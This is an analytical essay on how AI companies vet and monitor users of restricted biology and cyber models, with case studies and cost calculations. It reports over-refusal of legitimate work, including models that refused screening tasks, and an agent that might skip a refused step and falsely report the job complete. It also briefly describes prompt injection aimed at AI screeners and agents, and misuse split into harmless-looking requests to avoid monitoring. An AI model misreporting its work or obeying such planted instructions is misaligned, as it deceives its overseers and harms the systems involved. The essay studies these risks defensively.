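For the general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. The research must fit the institution's mission. The form also asks the organisation to declare that it has:

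- policies on misconduct and a way to report it
- basic controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access
- a named person responsible for insider threats and for overseeing the programme

The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. It must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone makes a claim over use that broke the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to this. OpenAI can ask for documents, but much of the form is the organisation's own statements. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions with service agreements. Approved customers get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks help with weapons.

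OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 to business customers in the United States. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) set three conditions: research with a clear public benefit, strong governance and safety oversight, and secure control over who uses the model. During the preview, OpenAI's *Request access* form required the person submitting it to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information. The organisation then had to limit access to people with an approved need.

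In *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide and offered a managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. On 11 September OpenAI ended the preview and made the models available globally through its trusted-access programme. The same kind of vetting still applies, so not everyone can sign up.

Mistakes in vetting matter more for GPT-Rosalind than for an ordinary model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and made trusted access its main safeguard. The model would still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI monitored its use, but didn't use automatic filters to block unsafe answers as the model wrote them. If a dishonest user got past the vetting and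 disguised a request well enough, OpenAI might discover the misuse only after the model had answered.

Approval mainly reduces refusals rather than adding new abilities. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for the general GPT-5.5. But OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology, and it did worse on virology and biological threat tests than GPT-5.5 Pro, a version of the general model that uses about ten times as much computing power.

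By November, OpenAI had split GPT-Rosalind into two levels, Discovery and Research. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery as suitable for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and Research as intended for work at the frontier of biology. Moving up to Research, which includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, requires a further review. Organisations that pass it are monitored less strictly than those with access only to Discovery.

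Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate Academic Plan, and the head of the laboratory submits the application. Laboratories in other countries need a business agreement with OpenAI, usually through their institution, so the worldwide opening helps companies more than small academic groups. One laboratory's approval doesn't cover everyone else with an email address at the same university. This limit is sensible because a university's reputation is little evidence of how well each of its hundreds of laboratories controls access.

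### How well anyone can check legitimacy

Few researchers have measured how accurately screeners can check a scientist's background. Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, compared AI models with people on the customer checks that DNA companies make. They based 41 customer profiles on real researchers in several regions and gave each an invented order for a sequence of concern. Seven of the researchers worked at institutions on a US government restrictions list, and another seven had no record of working with such sequences.

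Screeners had to decide whether each customer belonged to the institution they named, whether that institution was a genuine life sciences organisation and owned the customer's email domain, and whether the customer or institution was on a restrictions list. They also searched for earlier work relevant to the order. The study tested five AI models, each with web search alone and with extra tools for searching research papers and restrictions lists. Two of the study's authors, both experienced in this kind of screening, did the same work by hand.

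| | Best AI set-up, with human review | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on the first four checks | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The AI accuracy figure measures the model's decisions before a person reviewed them. That review accounted for about $1.08 of the $1.18 cost, so a cheaper model would save at most about $0.10. Neither cost includes writing to the customer for more documents, which can be the expensive part. Acelas and colleagues cite a British estimate of £73 for checking the customer behind a flagged order.

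Accuracy of 90% per check still leaves many customers with a mistake in their file. If errors were independent, all four checks would be right for only about 66% of customers (0.902⁴). Errors probably cluster in difficult cases, so the actual share would be higher. The comparison between AI and people is also rough. With 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 10 to 14 percentage points. The lead author also decided the correct answers and could often tell which screener had written a response.

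A decision can also be correct under the screening rules but unfair. The rules required a flag for a personal email address, even a reputable researcher's. The AI models missed a required flag in 15% of all their email-domain checks on Chinese customers, compared with under 5% for customers elsewhere. Applying the rules more strictly would have raised the models' scores but delayed more honest scientists. The study also selected researchers with a public record, so students, technicians and staff at secretive start-ups would probably be harder to verify.

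The main results don't show how well the checks would stop a deliberate impostor, because the profiles came from real people. In a separate small test, the researchers used an invented company called PathoSense Labs, whose web address differed from that of a real Belgian company only in its ending. Eight of the ten AI set-ups took information about the real company as evidence for the fake one, although all ten caught most of the other warning signs. Web pages and application forms can also contain hidden instructions for an AI screener to approve the customer.

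Acelas and colleagues suggest using the same approach to control access to AI models with biological capabilities, with people making the final decisions. Cheap background searches could free an AI company's staff to call institutions and examine unusual applicants. However, the researchers had to exclude several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these often refused to do the screening, citing biosecurity concerns.

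### A qualified scientist without an institution

Suppose Ines Duarte, a virologist with twenty published papers, has left her university and works from home on better ways to deliver gene therapy. Her identity and expertise are easy to confirm, but she has no employer to vouch for her.

NTI's framework works fairly well for a researcher who has no grant or institution. She could use membership of a scientific society to show a link to a relevant group, her papers to show she belongs to the scientific community, and her passport to confirm her identity. If she had a good reason, she could even use a level 4 tool through a host. Downloading one would be much harder, because without a grant or an institution she would have little independent evidence of her project.

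Under Know Your Scientist, she would need a sponsor, so the result would depend partly on whom she knows. Her old department might agree to sponsor her, but an equally good scientist who had left after a dispute, or who had trained in a country where the host trusted no institutions, might find nobody.

OpenAI's main routes would exclude her because she would be applying as an individual. She could register a company, but she would then have to declare a way to report misconduct and controls against insiders, even though she would be its only employee. She might have a better chance with OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive work and lists researchers among its intended users. Her project would still have to contribute to public health or preparedness.

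A researcher without an institution might find it easier to buy synthetic DNA than to use a biological AI model. On IBBIS's order form, people without institutional oversight can offer publications and collaborations as evidence of a legitimate use, although a delivery to her home would probably prompt more questions. Feldman and colleagues argue that people without an institution have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic agent. Excluding her from those tools may be justified to keep out lone attackers, whom their proposal is best suited to deter. Excluding her from everyday data analysis is much harder to justify, because a provider could check her publications and passport and let her use a hosted model with stricter monitoring.

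### An insider at a reputable laboratory

Suppose Tomas Lindqvist develops influenza vaccines at a respected institute and secretly wants to make a virus more dangerous. His passport, publications, grant and biosafety approval are all genuine. A colleague would truthfully confirm the project, and the institute would vouch for him. Every check would raise the provider's confidence in him.

His job would also help him get past the later layers. When the system flagged an output that resembled a viral protein, a reviewer would see a vaccine project and let him continue. Monitoring might detect a sudden move to an unrelated pathogen, but Feldman and colleagues concede that it would have difficulty detecting someone who tested the limits slowly while doing real work. They see a similar weakness with states that can set up front institutions, although banks' experience with hidden owners might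 help expose some of these institutions.

The institute and OpenAI would each see only part of what he was doing. His supervisor might notice unexplained experiments or DNA orders, while OpenAI could see his questions to the model. Organisations must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, which could bring this information together, but only after someone at the institute had become suspicious. Regularly comparing his questions with the approved project might reveal a mismatch sooner, but not if the misuse closely resembled his job.

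Marshall and colleagues recommend refusing the most dangerous requests from all users, which would limit Lindqvist without anyone having to judge his character. OpenAI keeps some limits of this kind in GPT-Rosalind. They work only if the model detects that a request is dangerous, and Lindqvist knows enough biology to ask for the same help in less obvious terms. If the checks on the model failed, he would still have to make the virus, and the institute's control of its laboratory and the DNA companies' screening might stop him.

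## Keeping verified access with the verified user

Vetting a user achieves little if somebody else can then use the account. A thief can steal it, and its owner can lend or sell it. Whoever ends up with the account gets its looser safeguards without passing any check.

The weaker of identity proofing and sign-in protection limits how confident a provider can be about who is using an account. Suppose a provider checked Karin Holt's identity in person and is 99.9% sure that it enrolled the right person. She signs in with only a password, and 5% of sign-ins to accounts like hers come from thieves. The chance that a given sign-in comes from her is then 0.999 × 0.95, or 94.9%. A perfect identity check would raise this only to 95%, while sign-in protection that cut the thieves' share to 0.1% would raise it to 99.8%. If the provider had been only 80% sure whom it enrolled, even flawless sign-in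 protection would leave the chance at 80%, because that protection would work just as well for an impostor's account.

### Why a physical key is harder to steal

Anyone who learns a password or a texted code can use it. If Karin Holt types hers into a fake sign-in page, the attacker's software can enter it on the real page within seconds.

A passkey lets a user sign in without typing anything into the site. When she registers one, her device creates a matching pair of keys, keeps the private one, and gives the public one to the service. At each sign-in, the service sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public key. The passkey works only with the genuine site's web address, so a fake page at another address can't get a usable signature.

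Passkeys differ in where they keep the private key. A synced passkey is stored in an online account, such as a password manager, which copies it to all of the user's devices. That helps if her phone breaks, but a thief who takes over the account may be able to load the passkey onto his own device. A hardware security key is a small object that she plugs into a computer or taps against a phone, and the private key never leaves it. She also can't easily lend it to a colleague in another city, although she could register a second key and post it to him.

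According to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, no phishing email can steal a physical key. But malware on Karin Holt's computer can copy the token her browser stores to keep her signed in. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* warns that a service remains open to such session theft unless it requires the key for every request.

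### OpenAI's rules for individuals

OpenAI tightened its sign-in rule during 2026 and then extended the deadline for existing users. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (OpenAI, 2026) presented an optional setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys. On 1 June the company made this setting compulsory for its most permissive cyber models, but still accepted passkeys stored in software. In August it announced that every individual in Daybreak would need a hardware key from 1 September. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, announced on 1 September that the mandate had begun, but OpenAI later gave existing users until 1 October.

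Users must register two secure sign-in methods, at least one of which must be a physical key with current FIDO2 certification. When a user registers the key, it sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI uses to confirm that the key qualifies. A passkey stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager doesn't count as a physical key, but it can serve as the second method.

A strong sign-in method does little good if an attacker can get around it by claiming to have lost it. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes the usual methods, which are having a victim's phone number transferred to another SIM card, breaking into the victim's email, and tricking support staff. OpenAI therefore turns off recovery by email and text message, and its support staff can't reset the password or add a new sign-in method.

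A user who loses every sign-in method has to enter one of the single-use recovery keys saved at enrolment. OpenAI unlocks the account 48 hours later. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* warns that a user who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently.

The two-day wait gives the real owner some time to notice a thief. But OpenAI's published recovery steps don't include a new identity check, so somebody who found Karin Holt's recovery keys might be able to take over her verified account when the wait ends. OpenAI could ask for a fresh selfie and compare it with the one from enrolment, but it would have to keep her face data for longer.

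Users who turn off the security setting, or no longer have a qualifying key, can lose their Daybreak approval. They keep their account and chats but get the ordinary safeguards. To regain approval, they have to correct the settings, verify their identity again and go through another review, which may not approve them. This should stop a thief who has replaced the account's security settings, because he would need to pass the identity check, but it is also hard on honest users who made a mistake. OpenAI also describes a suspension during which users remain identity-verified, but doesn't explain when that becomes a loss of approval.

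Someone who registers one physical key and one synced passkey can still sign in after losing the physical key, but no longer qualifies for Daybreak. A second physical key avoids the problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* reports that the pair OpenAI offers with Yubico costs $68.

Forrester objects that hardware keys may be unavailable in some countries and hard to use for people with limited dexterity or vision. It suggests software passkeys combined with continuing checks on how and where someone uses the account. That would exclude fewer people, but the passkey would be easier to copy than a hardware key. Requiring a hardware key seems justified for a model that writes working exploits. It seems less justified for Daybreak Blue, which hardly changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol answered the attack-like requests in OpenAI's test.

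OpenAI's rules for organisations are less specific about sign-in. Its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* requires organisations with Red access to enforce single sign-on, so staff use their employer's login page, which can still accept a password. In April OpenAI let organisations attest that their single sign-on resisted phishing, so it may know less about how a Red user signs in than about how an individual with Blue does.

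### Anthropic's controls by tier

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program also covers the computers, networks and software keys that a team uses. The table shows what each of Anthropic's controls makes harder.

| Control | Where it applies | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of proof at sign-in | Defense Access until 15 December 2026 | Using a stolen password alone |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | Red Team and Specialized Access; Defense Access from 15 December | Stealing a login through a fake page |
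| Short-lived API keys | Defense Access until 15 December | Using a leaked key for months |
| Accounts at the company's domain | Red Team and Specialized Access | Keeping access after leaving the job |
| Devices the organisation controls | Red Team and Specialized Access | Working from a personal computer that nobody has secured |
| Outbound network controls | Red Team and Specialized Access | Sending stolen data out, or reaching systems outside the test |
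| Background checks | Red Team and Specialized Access | Placing a known offender on the team |
| Single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection | Specialized Access | Using a forgotten login or copying an open session |
| Seat limit | 75 for Red Team Access, 25 for Specialized Access | Spreading access beyond the testing team |

API keys need separate rules because a program can't tap a physical security key, and anyone who copies an API key can use it. Programmers sometimes publish one by accident in code they share. If a key lasts seven days and a thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average. That is much better than a key that never expires, but it still gives the thief enough time to ask for an exploit. A thief who still has access to the company's systems can also copy the replacement key.

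From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves that it is running in the customer's own systems and receives a temporary credential, so it has no permanent secret to leak. For the two upper tiers, Anthropic's application instructions ask customers to replace keys every seven days, but its setup instructions require keys to be turned off. The setup rule probably takes precedence for customers of Anthropic's developer console, because the console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply.

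The seat limits reduce the number of accounts an attacker can try. If each account had a 1% chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others, a team of 25 would have a 22% chance of losing at least one and a team of 75 would have a 53% chance. Every organisation administrator takes up a seat. If a customer exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it removes the excess, so administrators have a strong reason to remove people who no longer need the access.

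Anthropic can enforce seat limits and key settings through its own software. It relies on the organisation's own statement about the condition of laptops, network controls and background checks, and a careless employer could make an incorrect statement in good faith.

### Access through an employer, a cloud platform or a product

When an organisation applies to Daybreak, OpenAI may ask it to complete a "Know Your Business" check through Persona, which emails the contact named on the form. OpenAI then makes its own assessment. After approval, the organisation's owners choose which employees and projects get access. OpenAI has therefore verified the hospitals, which have vouched for Karin Holt.

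An employer's subscription partly determines how narrowly it can grant access. Anthropic's Enterprise customers can assign Defense Access to particular roles. On the cheaper Team plan it applies to every user, so a forty-person firm that wants it for two security engineers also gives it to the receptionist. She is unlikely to misuse it, but an attacker who steals her login can use the same model as the engineers.

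Cloud platforms add another company between the developer and the user. Anthropic requires a customer to link its cloud account to a verified Anthropic organisation, usually by running a command that shows the applicant administers that account. The link shows that the approved organisation controls the cloud account, but it does not identify who sends each request. Customers on Amazon Bedrock still need approval from OpenAI to use Daybreak.

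Products create a bigger gap, because their users may be unknown to both the developer and the approved company. Suppose a security firm with Red access built a website where anyone could paste in a program and receive an exploit. OpenAI would have verified the firm, but the firm might know only its customers' card numbers, and every customer would in effect have Red access. OpenAI therefore bars approved users from reselling Daybreak, passing other people's requests through it, or embedding it in a product. In its partner programme for companies that serve customers, OpenAI helps build the product's safeguards before launch.

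Anthropic makes finer distinctions, and each service or product needs its own approval:

| Type of service | What the customer can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access only, with data retention |
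| Unconstrained product | Prompt the model, for example | Not available |

The less a customer can influence the model, the less it matters that nobody has verified them. A client who receives only a reviewed report can't use the firm's access to plan an attack on a third company, but the firm must still confirm that the client owns the systems it wants tested. Anthropic treats unapproved external use as grounds for removal from the programme. Such use may be hard to detect, since a firm's own tests and its tests for clients can produce very similar requests.

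### Agents that act for a verified person

The same question arises when someone in an approved organisation uses a software agent. Karin Holt might sign in with her security key on Monday morning and set up an agent that examines the hospitals' code all night. OpenAI allows approved "users or services" to send requests with a key from an approved project, so the agent's requests can be within the rules, but they aren't evidence that she wanted any particular one. Ansari points out that customer checks designed for large, identifiable computing jobs are hard to apply to streams of small requests that software generates.

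The agent might misunderstand which servers it may test, or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a file. Verifying Karin Holt more thoroughly would not prevent either problem. Asking her to tap her key before every request would keep her in control but make the agent almost useless. Forrester notes that even occasional taps could interrupt automated work or emergency access. A provider could instead require a tap only for risky steps, such as running an exploit against a live server.

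OpenAI recommends something close to this for Codex, its coding agent. In auto-review mode, a separate check examines each action that needs extra permissions before it runs and can block it if it risks serious damage. OpenAI "strongly" encourages Daybreak customers to use this mode but does not require it. It also advises them to isolate the agent from production systems and the open internet, specify what the agent may test, and name the people who run and review the work.

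By default, OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses, so a thief who copied the hospitals' key could not use it from a computer elsewhere. This restriction would not stop an agent that misbehaves inside the hospitals' network, because its requests would still come from an approved address. Outbound network controls, which Anthropic requires for its upper tiers, suit that problem better because they can stop the agent from reaching an outside target.

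### Monitoring customers who want no records kept

After approving a user, a provider can look for misuse in the user's requests, but it needs some record of the conversation. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and answers. Some business customers instead have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their content after processing a request. Hospitals and banks may want this to protect patients and clients, and security teams may want it to keep unfixed flaws secret.

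OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that its existing checks for such customers examine each interaction separately, so they can miss a project like Daniel Moss's, in which every question looks harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the problem by requiring 30 days' data retention from business customers using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The policy took effect on 9 June, with exceptions for some organisations. Anthropic's cyber programme also requires retention by default, though exempt organisations can take part without it for internal work.

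OpenAI is trying to combine monitoring with zero retention through Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay in storage the customer controls. Software examines related conversations together, and if it finds signs of misuse, OpenAI learns only the category and severity. The customer gets the full alert, investigates it, and can show OpenAI the conversation to appeal. OpenAI generally requires this system for GPT-6 Cyber projects with zero retention.

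Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was not yet generally available in early December. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, alerts go to the customer, who has to provide staff to handle them, and nobody at Anthropic reads them.

Sending alerts to the customer works well if one employee of an honest organisation misbehaves. The hospitals' security manager can find out whether Karin Holt had permission for a test, which an AI company would struggle to do from the conversation alone. But if the organisation itself is the attacker, as when Moss registers a one-person firm and gets approval, the full alert goes to the attacker. OpenAI would still receive its limited signal and could close Moss's account, but it couldn't distinguish his attack from a similar authorised test unless he shared the conversation.

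OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff can then read flagged conversations. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing before making this change, which protects honest customers from secret changes to their terms but also gives dishonest ones time to stop any misuse.

### Extra checks, renewal and removal

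Providers can respond to a suspicious request without ending a user's access. OpenAI's system may block the request, slow it down or send it to a fallback model. Providers can also use a step-up check, which asks for new evidence when a user's needs or behaviour change. For example, when OpenAI introduced Red, customers already approved for GPT-5.5-Cyber needed a separate approval to use it.

Neither company's help pages give an expiry date for an approval. Anthropic makes teams replace a software key after a week, but under the published rules a testing firm could lose both of its certified testers and keep its access without a new review. Annual renewal would catch such changes but create more paperwork for every honest firm. Providers could shorten the process by asking only whether the original evidence still holds. Single sign-on helps when people leave, because an employer that closes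 someone's work account also ends their access to the model.

Anthropic says it can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification, but by late November it offered some users another attempt.

Removing a whole organisation because of one employee would also stop the work of colleagues who did nothing wrong. The organisation's administrator can instead withdraw access from the employee or project involved, and OpenAI says such changes take about 10 to 15 minutes to apply.

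## Whether graded checks reduce misuse, and what they cost

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle behind graded access: defenders should get advanced capabilities broadly, but access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Whether this reduces misuse at an acceptable cost depends on four premises:

- Serious misuse depends on capabilities that a provider can fence off.
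- Malicious users pass strong checks less often than honest ones.
- The burden falls on few people.
- People whom the provider refuses have no equally good substitute.

If the first, second or fourth premise is false, the checks prevent little misuse. If only the third is false, they may prevent a good deal of it, but not enough to justify their drawbacks.

### Attacks that need a restricted capability

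Many attackers break in without exploiting a software flaw. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a 2025 Verizon report in which intruders used a flaw in 20% of breaches, stolen credentials in 22% and phishing in 16%. The security firm Mandiant's figure for flaws was higher, at 33% of the cases where it could identify how intruders got in. Restricting exploit writing does nothing about the other routes, and a provider can hardly restrict phishing emails, since any model that can write business letters can write them.

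But a fifth to a third of break-ins is still a large share, and those figures come from a time when new exploits were scarce. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into iPhones through unknown flaws. A model that could find such exploits cheaply would give ordinary criminals something that only governments and rich buyers could afford. Pesoli and colleagues caution that a cheap list of suspected flaws is far from a working attack, which must also be reliable and hard to detect. That is a reason to restrict help with the last steps of an attack and leave most flaw-finding open.

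A restriction also has to hold when people try to get round it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outside partner tested Anthropic's Fable 5 with harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known tricks for defeating safeguards. This is good evidence about attackers who ask outright, but it doesn't cover Daniel Moss's method of spreading a project over many harmless-looking questions.

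Providers could also decide more carefully what to restrict. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that broad topic bans block too many defenders. They propose judging the technical content of a request on five scales: its contribution to an attack, its offensive risk, its complexity, its benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users are likely to need it. Common requests that help defenders a lot and attackers little would then need no identity check. This would reduce the number of cases in which identity matters, but it couldn't distinguish Karin Holt's request for the React exploit from Moss's, because the content is the same.

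### Who fails the check

The attackers who could do the most damage are often the best at passing checks. A state can set up a company with real employees, and a laboratory insider has genuine papers. Moss needs only his own passport to pass an identity check.

A check can still be useful if it is harder for attackers to pass than for honest applicants. An established testing firm already has accreditation and client references, while an impostor would have to earn or forge them. OpenAI also does not rely on the check alone. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the company trained its newest cyber model to be more cautious about users' intent, which should help when an approved user reveals a harmful purpose.

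Nobody knows how much more often attackers fail under graded checks, because companies can't count the impostors they miss. The share of attackers stopped can also be misleading. Suppose ten attackers apply, nine of them opportunists and one a state team that would do as much harm as the other nine together. A check that stops only the nine opportunists stops 90% of the attackers but prevents half the harm.

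### A million users and ten attackers

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has a million users, ten of them malicious. Its identity check stops 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of honest ones. The provider can check everyone, or only the 20,000 users who apply for the top tier, where the model writes exploits. The table gives averages, so 0.5 attackers means a 50% chance of one attacker.

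| Who is checked | Attackers among them | Attackers stopped | Attackers admitted | Honest users refused | Honest users refused per attacker stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20,000 | 2,222 |
| 20,000 applicants | 10 | 9 | 1 | 400 | 44 |
| 20,000 applicants | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 400 | 89 |
| 20,000 applicants | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 400 | 444 |
| 20,000 applicants | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 400 | 2,222 |

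Checking only the top tier cuts the number of honest people refused from 20,000 to 400, whichever tier the attackers use. Each refusal also does less harm, because the person can still use the ordinary model. But the provider refuses fewer honest people per attacker stopped only if attackers are more likely than other users to apply for the top tier. In the last row, both groups apply at the same rate, 2%, so the ratio is the same as if the provider checked all one million users.

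Attackers who don't apply may have given up, or they may be using the ordinary model, a stolen account or a downloaded model instead. The provider's application records look the same in each case, so a provider that has caught nobody can't tell whether its check deters attackers.

The value of the check also depends on the alternative. Compared with giving the top tier to anyone who asks, the check keeps out nine of ten attackers and 400 honest people. Compared with refusing everyone, it gives about 19,600 honest people access but also lets in one attacker. The second tradeoff could be worthwhile for exploits but terrible for help with a pandemic virus, because a single attacker can do much more harm with the virus.

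Repeated applications also change the result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 10% chance of passing each time would have a 41% chance of getting in within five attempts, while an honest applicant would almost never fail twice. But real attempts are not independent, because a forged certificate that fails once will probably fail again, as will an honest person who still lacks the right document.

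### How often safeguards block legitimate work

Trusted-access programmes are meant to reduce the burden that safeguards place on legitimate users. OpenAI acknowledges that the filters on GPT-5.6 Sol can block legitimate defensive work, but the published evidence on how often this happens is incomplete.

Anthropic has given one figure for real use: Fable 5's filters trigger in under 5% of sessions, according to The Hacker News, and an Opus model then takes over. The figure includes correct blocks, so mistaken ones must be rarer. But it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about exploits. If security professionals accounted for 2% of sessions and the filters interrupted half of theirs, that would be only 1% of all sessions.

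*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's account of the two models, defends the filters by arguing that Anthropic would never have released the stronger model to the public without them, so the real alternative was to use Opus all the time. That is a fair answer to anyone who compares Fable 5 with an unrestricted model, but it doesn't show that the filters had to be so broad. The commentary itself calls for Anthropic to reduce the 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%.

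Newer models do not always block less. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5 at launch, but its filters still trigger more readily than Opus 5's because the company chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related coding requests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

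Biology has more precise figures, though they come from test questions rather than from scientists at work. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) tested models on a public set of questions labelled legitimate. Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. A model that answered everything would also refuse none, so a zero doesn't necessarily indicate better safeguards.

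Mahato tested 104 pairs of questions, each with a harmless version and one that a model should refuse. Opus 4.5 refused 92 of the harmful versions and 31 of the harmless ones. It refused no routine laboratory tasks in the final test. Wrongful refusals therefore seem to be concentrated in sensitive subjects, where a legitimacy check could help most. Experts have not independently confirmed which questions are harmless, so some of the 31 refusals may have been correct.

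These figures also do not show that the refusals made anyone safer, because Mahato's study did not measure biological risk. *RefusalBench* (2026), which compares 19 models on biology questions, treats it as an open question whether refusals mainly impede legitimate research.

The largest set of real requests from defenders still involves models from 2024. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They refused half of the prompts that contained such a word and also mentioned the student's authorisation. Campbell and colleagues worry most about software agents, because a person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent might skip the step and report the job complete, leaving the system exposed.

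Approval does not always reduce refusals by much. In OpenAI's test, Daybreak Blue barely changed how often GPT-5.6 Sol answered attack-like requests, while the specialised model under Red answered nearly all of them. The security firm SpecterOps, an early customer, said the specialised model took less than a day to do work that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks. OpenAI selected that testimonial, and the gain may come as much from a more capable model as from fewer refusals.

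### What the companies have not published

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak. The programme is therefore well past the pilot stage, but OpenAI did not say how many had applied, so we can't tell how selective it is. Anthropic's help page for its Cyber Verification Program doesn't give the programme's size.

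Neither company reports on its programme pages how many applicants it refused, how many refusals it later reversed, or how many approved users it caught misusing their access. OpenAI says on its application form that its checks and other safeguards together "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm", but outsiders can't test that claim without those figures.

Besides pass and failure rates, a company could track confirmed fraud, complaints, and the time staff take to resolve them, as NIST's guidelines recommend. It could publish most of these totals without giving attackers anything to copy. It could also compare the evidence offered by users it later banned with the evidence from everyone else. If banned users had mostly relied on redacted test reports, for example, the company would know to tighten its requirements for those reports. The totals would show whether the programme was admitting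 many attackers or turning away many honest people, though no set of totals would show how many attacks it had prevented.

### What a refused attacker can use instead

Downloadable models have become a serious substitute for frontier models (the most capable available) on some hacking tasks. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, describes tests by the security company XBOW in which cheaper models, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, performed strongly on many such tasks. About six months earlier, models in this class had struggled with moderately complex, multi-step jobs. Frontier models were still better at individual tasks in August, but they could cost far more to run.

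A low price can make up for a lower success rate. Suppose a cheap model succeeds at a task 20% of the time and costs a tenth as much as a frontier model that succeeds 70% of the time. For the price of one frontier attempt, an attacker can run the cheap model ten times and, if the attempts are independent, has an 89% chance of at least one success. This works well for exploits, because the attacker can test each one on a private copy of the target's software. It fails for tasks that the cheap model cannot do at all, so refusing access to a frontier model prevents the most misuse on those tasks.

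The fourth premise also counts against the third. If a refused attacker has no good substitute, neither does an honest person whom the provider refuses by mistake, so a check does the most harm to honest users where it is most useful. An honest user may even have fewer substitutes than an attacker. Karin Holt's hospitals may forbid her to run an unapproved model on their systems, as Campbell and colleagues expect many employers to do, while Moss can use any model he likes. In that case, wrongly refusing Holt would set her back more than correctly refusing Moss would hinder him.

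### People who cannot pass

An average refusal rate can hide a group that is refused much more often. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants in the example have no accepted document or no employer, and 300 of the 400 wrongful refusals are in this group. Their refusal rate is 30%, while everyone else's is about 0.5%. Neither figure includes people who never apply because the rules exclude them. For example, an independent security researcher who reads that Red Team Access is only for organisations will probably not apply.

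A missing document is the easier problem to solve. Under NIST's guidelines, someone who has passed a check at least as strict as the applicant's can vouch for the applicant's identity. A provider could adopt this rule without knowing anything more about the applicant's work.

People without an institution need a different kind of check. NIST's vouching rules do not cover whether someone is eligible for a service, so they wouldn't help Ines Duarte, the virologist who works from home and can already prove her identity with a passport. A provider could ask two established researchers to confirm her project and accept some responsibility for it. That would open the programme to scientists who have left their employer but whose colleagues still trust them. It would do little for someone who trained abroad and knows nobody on the provider's list.

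### What everyone else gives up

Everyone the provider checks loses some privacy, including the people who pass. The provider in the example would have to collect identity records from a million people to stop nine attackers by checking all its users. If it checked only the top tier, it would collect records from 20,000. This reduction may be the best argument for grading, since it holds however few attackers apply.

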